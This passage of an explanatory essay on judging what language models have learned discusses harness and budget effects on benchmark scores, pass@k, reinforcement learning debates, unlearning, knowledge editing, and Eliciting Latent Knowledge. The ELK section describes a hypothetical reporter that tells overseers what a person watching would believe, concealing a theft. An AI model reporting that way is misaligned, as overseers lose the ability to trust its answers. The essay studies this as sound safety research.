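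Training on immediate answers can also teach a model only those answers. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment with invented couples, the training included immediate answers for 450 sets of facts. On the other 243, the models' immediate answers were no better than chance, although they could work out the answers in writing. Stored answers to practised questions don't help with new ones, just as the table for the stone game doesn't help with a pile of 100.

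Dietterich would call a successful case speed-up learning, because the model could already reach the same answers in writing. On the bounded view, the model has learned something if it now gives correct answers within a limit that its written steps used to exceed, including on problems it hasn't practised. But when the model answers immediately, people can check only the result, whereas they can check a written solution line by line, even if it doesn't always show how the model reached its answer.

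## How a test can tell whether a model has learned something

A model's test score depends partly on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, samples, tools, time or further training that testers use to draw answers out of the model. People usually take a higher score as a sign that the model has learned something, but it may only mean that the testers improved their elicitation.

### Two scores for one model

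ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and win in as few moves as possible. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

A *harness* is the program that connects a model to a test. It gives the model each position, passes on its moves, and controls how much of its earlier work remains available to it. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and condensed the record when it got too long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

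| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra was the same model in every run, so extra training can't explain the difference. It did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it.

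OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes the likely reason, though it concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost access to its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are more capable than their scores indicate, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation.

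ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Any claim about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game therefore needs to specify how much it may remember.

Readers can easily mix up the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

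### What $300 buys

A budget can affect a score as much as a harness does. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

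Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. Over all its attempts, it solved five.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about 11 times as much as Astra's original run. Most of the other 63 conjectures remained unresolved after two to five attempts each.

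The official count of two also depended on the prices used to set the budget. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test for *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. This gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget, and it disproved conjecture 1, which Erdős first posed in 1931. The disproof cost $405 at the correct prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. That is reasonable if the test measures what a model can do for $300, but Astra had still found a disproof.

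A failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may find a good argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, with or without the help of AI. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra's score of three per cent was therefore a poor guide to what AI systems could do with other methods and budgets.

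Astra can't have memorised a solution, because nobody had published one before the test. But every result proved in Lean follows from its axioms, so on the closure view any system that has the axioms already knew the results. The test is informative only because it limits the resources a model may use to find the proofs.

### Right once in 500 attempts

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Testers often take several samples and report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

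pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a probability p = 0.002 of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 40 per cent for 256 samples and 87 per cent for 1,024.

Testers don't know p, so they take n samples, count the number c that are right, and calculate how often k samples picked at random from the n would include a right one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For instance, if one of four samples is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50 per cent.

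It would be odd to say that a model knows an answer it gives only about twice in 1,024 attempts. Someone still has to pick out the two right answers from more than a thousand wrong ones. If a program can do this, as Lean can with proofs, the model and the program together can usually find the answer. Without such a program, you can't tell from the model's answers which one is right, and the most common one is probably wrong.

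Finding an answer and recognising it are therefore separate abilities. Models with hidden knowledge have the opposite problem. A probe can pick out the right answer, but the model never produces it.

A high pass@k can also result from guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random 1,024 times has a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once.

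### What reinforcement learning adds

Pass@k is central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. This has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

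*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

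Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, in both programming and mathematics. The trained models had higher pass@k scores at small k, but the base models, which lacked this training, eventually overtook them as k increased.

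The curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems five per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is five per cent, but its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. After training, it solves 60 of the problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 is now 54 per cent, but its pass@256 can't exceed 60 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found further evidence that training mostly brings out existing abilities. On 30 AIME problems, the trained model solved 19, all among the 23 the base model could solve. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability. To account for guessing, the researchers removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer correctly without any working, then read its solutions to the hardest ones left. Of the seven it had solved, one was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution.

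Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning, whereas distillation from a stronger model can. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It identifies 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model solved all 29 before training when given up to 64 attempts at each.

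One reason for this is that the method can't learn from a problem if every sample fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain this with the formula that a common training method uses to decide how strongly to encourage each solution:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every solution in a group is wrong, each r equals the mean and every A is zero, so the rewards provide no training signal. With p = 0.002 and groups of eight, this happens in 98 per cent of groups.

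Cai and colleagues got around the problem by showing models a few worked solutions from a stronger model before continuing the reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models' level. But the solutions came from another model, so this result doesn't show what a model can discover by itself.

#### Longer training and new combinations

Other researchers think that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early or chose the wrong tasks. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* that a small model they had trained for more than 2,000 steps solved some problems its base model never solved, however many samples they took.

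A fall in pass@256 also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, because the model can lose the ability to solve some problems while learning to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed only problems that the base model had failed to solve, and found that some became solvable during training. Luck may explain part of this, since a model with a 0.002 chance of solving a problem in each sample will fail in all 256 samples 60 per cent of the time, and might succeed in the next 256. But pass@256 on the whole test also rose above the base model's when training used only problems on which all eight samples had failed.

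In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They invented functions that change strings of letters and taught a model what each one does. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve new combinations, including some with more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect.

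The training problems have to require the model to combine skills. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on single functions, the model improved at those but couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics: models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Training on joined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest model got 69 per cent right, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning.

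Two experiments with artificial tasks seem to conflict on whether new methods emerge. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. On harder problems, models that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60 per cent, and those that had learned only to work backwards at about 50 per cent. Models that had seen both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95 per cent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear.

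By contrast, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a base model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 samples, but after reinforcement learning it could solve them within 16. The paper attributes this to the model building usable procedures from simple steps it had previously carried out unreliably.

Probabilities help reconcile these results. Suppose a solution has five steps, and a model gets each right ten per cent of the time. It gets all five right with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so even 1,024 samples have only about a one per cent chance of including a correct solution. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem 59 per cent of the time. Researchers could describe this as a new ability, or as only an improvement in steps the model could already perform.

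We also can't settle the matter by asking whether a solution was "already in" the base model, because a model that gives every token some probability can produce any text with enough samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to numbers of samples that are practical to draw. The dispute is therefore about how much computation a solution takes, like the one between the closure view and the bounded view.

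The most recent work suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already seen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly trained model. When the model had first studied correct solutions to the same questions, only pass@1 clearly improved. In arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gives but not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

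### Removing a fact that others imply

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model, perhaps because it is private or dangerous. A model that stops giving the answer might still be able to work it out, so developers may be wrong to think they have succeeded.

Suppose a model has learned these facts about a family:

- Ruth is Omar's mother.
- Omar is Lena's father.
- Nina and Lena are full sisters.
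- Ruth is Nina's grandmother.
- Ruth is Lena's grandmother.

A developer deletes the last fact. The model can still derive it from the first two, because a father's mother is a grandmother. If the developer also deletes "Ruth is Omar's mother", the model can use the third and fourth instead, because full sisters have the same grandmothers. To remove the fact for good, the developer has to break both derivations, which means deleting at least two other facts that nobody wanted to remove. There are four ways to choose the two, one from each derivation.

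In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruihan Wu and colleagues say a model has *deeply unlearned* a fact if the fact can no longer be deduced from what the model retains. They trained models on an invented set of family relations and tried four methods of removing single facts. The methods either left the model with enough other facts to deduce the removed one or destroyed many unrelated facts.

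Their standard is strict, since a model may fail to draw a conclusion that its remaining facts imply. The models that learned about Russ and his spouse couldn't combine two such facts without writing out the steps. A model that has lost only the last fact about Ruth might therefore fail a test if it must answer immediately but pass if it can reason first.

A model can also retain a supposedly deleted fact directly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that developers had tried to remove, then tested them on others that the models couldn't infer from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so the retraining must have brought back facts that were still in the network.

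Developers can instead keep a fact out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, found that models trained without texts about biological threats were much harder to retrain on the subject, though they could still use such information if it was in the prompt. But omitting a fact doesn't help if the rest of the data implies it. In *Connecting the Dots*, from 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning.

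Changing a fact in a model causes similar problems. If a developer edits the model so that Ivan is Lena's father, the model should also identify Ivan's mother as Lena's grandmother. In a 2023 paper, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits and their consequences. Leading editing methods often failed to make the related changes, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. The same year, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues reported in *MQuAKE* that edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but did very poorly on questions that combined it with other facts.

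A developer can't work out from logic alone which related facts to change. If she changes Lena's father to Ivan, he could also become the father of Lena's sister Nina, or the two girls could become half-sisters. A tester has to choose one of these outcomes before she can mark the model's answer as wrong.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may also have worked out something that its users can't check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

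"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have computed that this will happen, but its forecast would still show a diamond.

The owners want to train a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal numbers to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. The reporter's answers could end up based on what the predictor has computed or on what a person watching the video would believe. Both kinds of reporter do equally well in training, but only the first kind reveals the theft.

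The report considers favouring the reporter that needs less computation, in the hope that reading off an answer takes less computation than imitating a person's reasoning. But the predictor might represent the world so differently from people that translating its conclusions takes more computation than the imitation.

To judge whether a reporter has succeeded, we have to separate what the predictor knows from what someone could compute from it. Suppose the thief's identity follows from details in the predictor's data, but working it out would take a month of calculation that the predictor never does. If the predictor counts as knowing everything that follows from its data, an honest reporter would have to solve the crime. A reporter with unlimited time could ignore the predictor's work and start from the raw video, much like a cryptographer's extractor without a time limit. But if the predictor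 counts as knowing only what it has stored as a sentence, it may not know about the theft at all.

The owners want something between these extremes, namely conclusions that the predictor has already reached and uses in its forecasts, even if translating them takes some work. The report doesn't define this boundary exactly and focuses on cases in which the predictor clearly has the information.

### What a test report has to state

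Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about claims that AI has solved open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, nobody can work out a success rate. Readers also need to know the conditions of the test.

| What to state | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Time and money allowed | whether a model that failed had run out of either |
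| Number of samples, and who or what chose among them | whether the model could pick out its own right answer |
| Tools and memory | how much of the work a calculator, a program or the harness did |
| Prompts | whether different wording would have changed the result |
| Further training | whether it taught the answers or brought out stored ones |
| Information in the prompt | whether the model could derive the answer from the question itself |

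Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives many of these details for another set of unsolved problems. Models can run Python and other commands, search the web, and write up to a million tokens per attempt, and they get four attempts at each problem.

To show that a model has learned something, the tester also has to test it under the same conditions before and after training, on questions that weren't in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on the stone game with piles of up to 100. In a clear report, the developer might state that the prompt contained the rules but not the winning strategy, and that the model had one sample, no tools and no written steps. The developer might then report that the model found the winning move for 30 per cent of piles between 101 and 1,000 before training and 95 per cent afterwards. A defender of closure could still classify this as speed-up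 learning, but both sides would know how the model's performance had changed.
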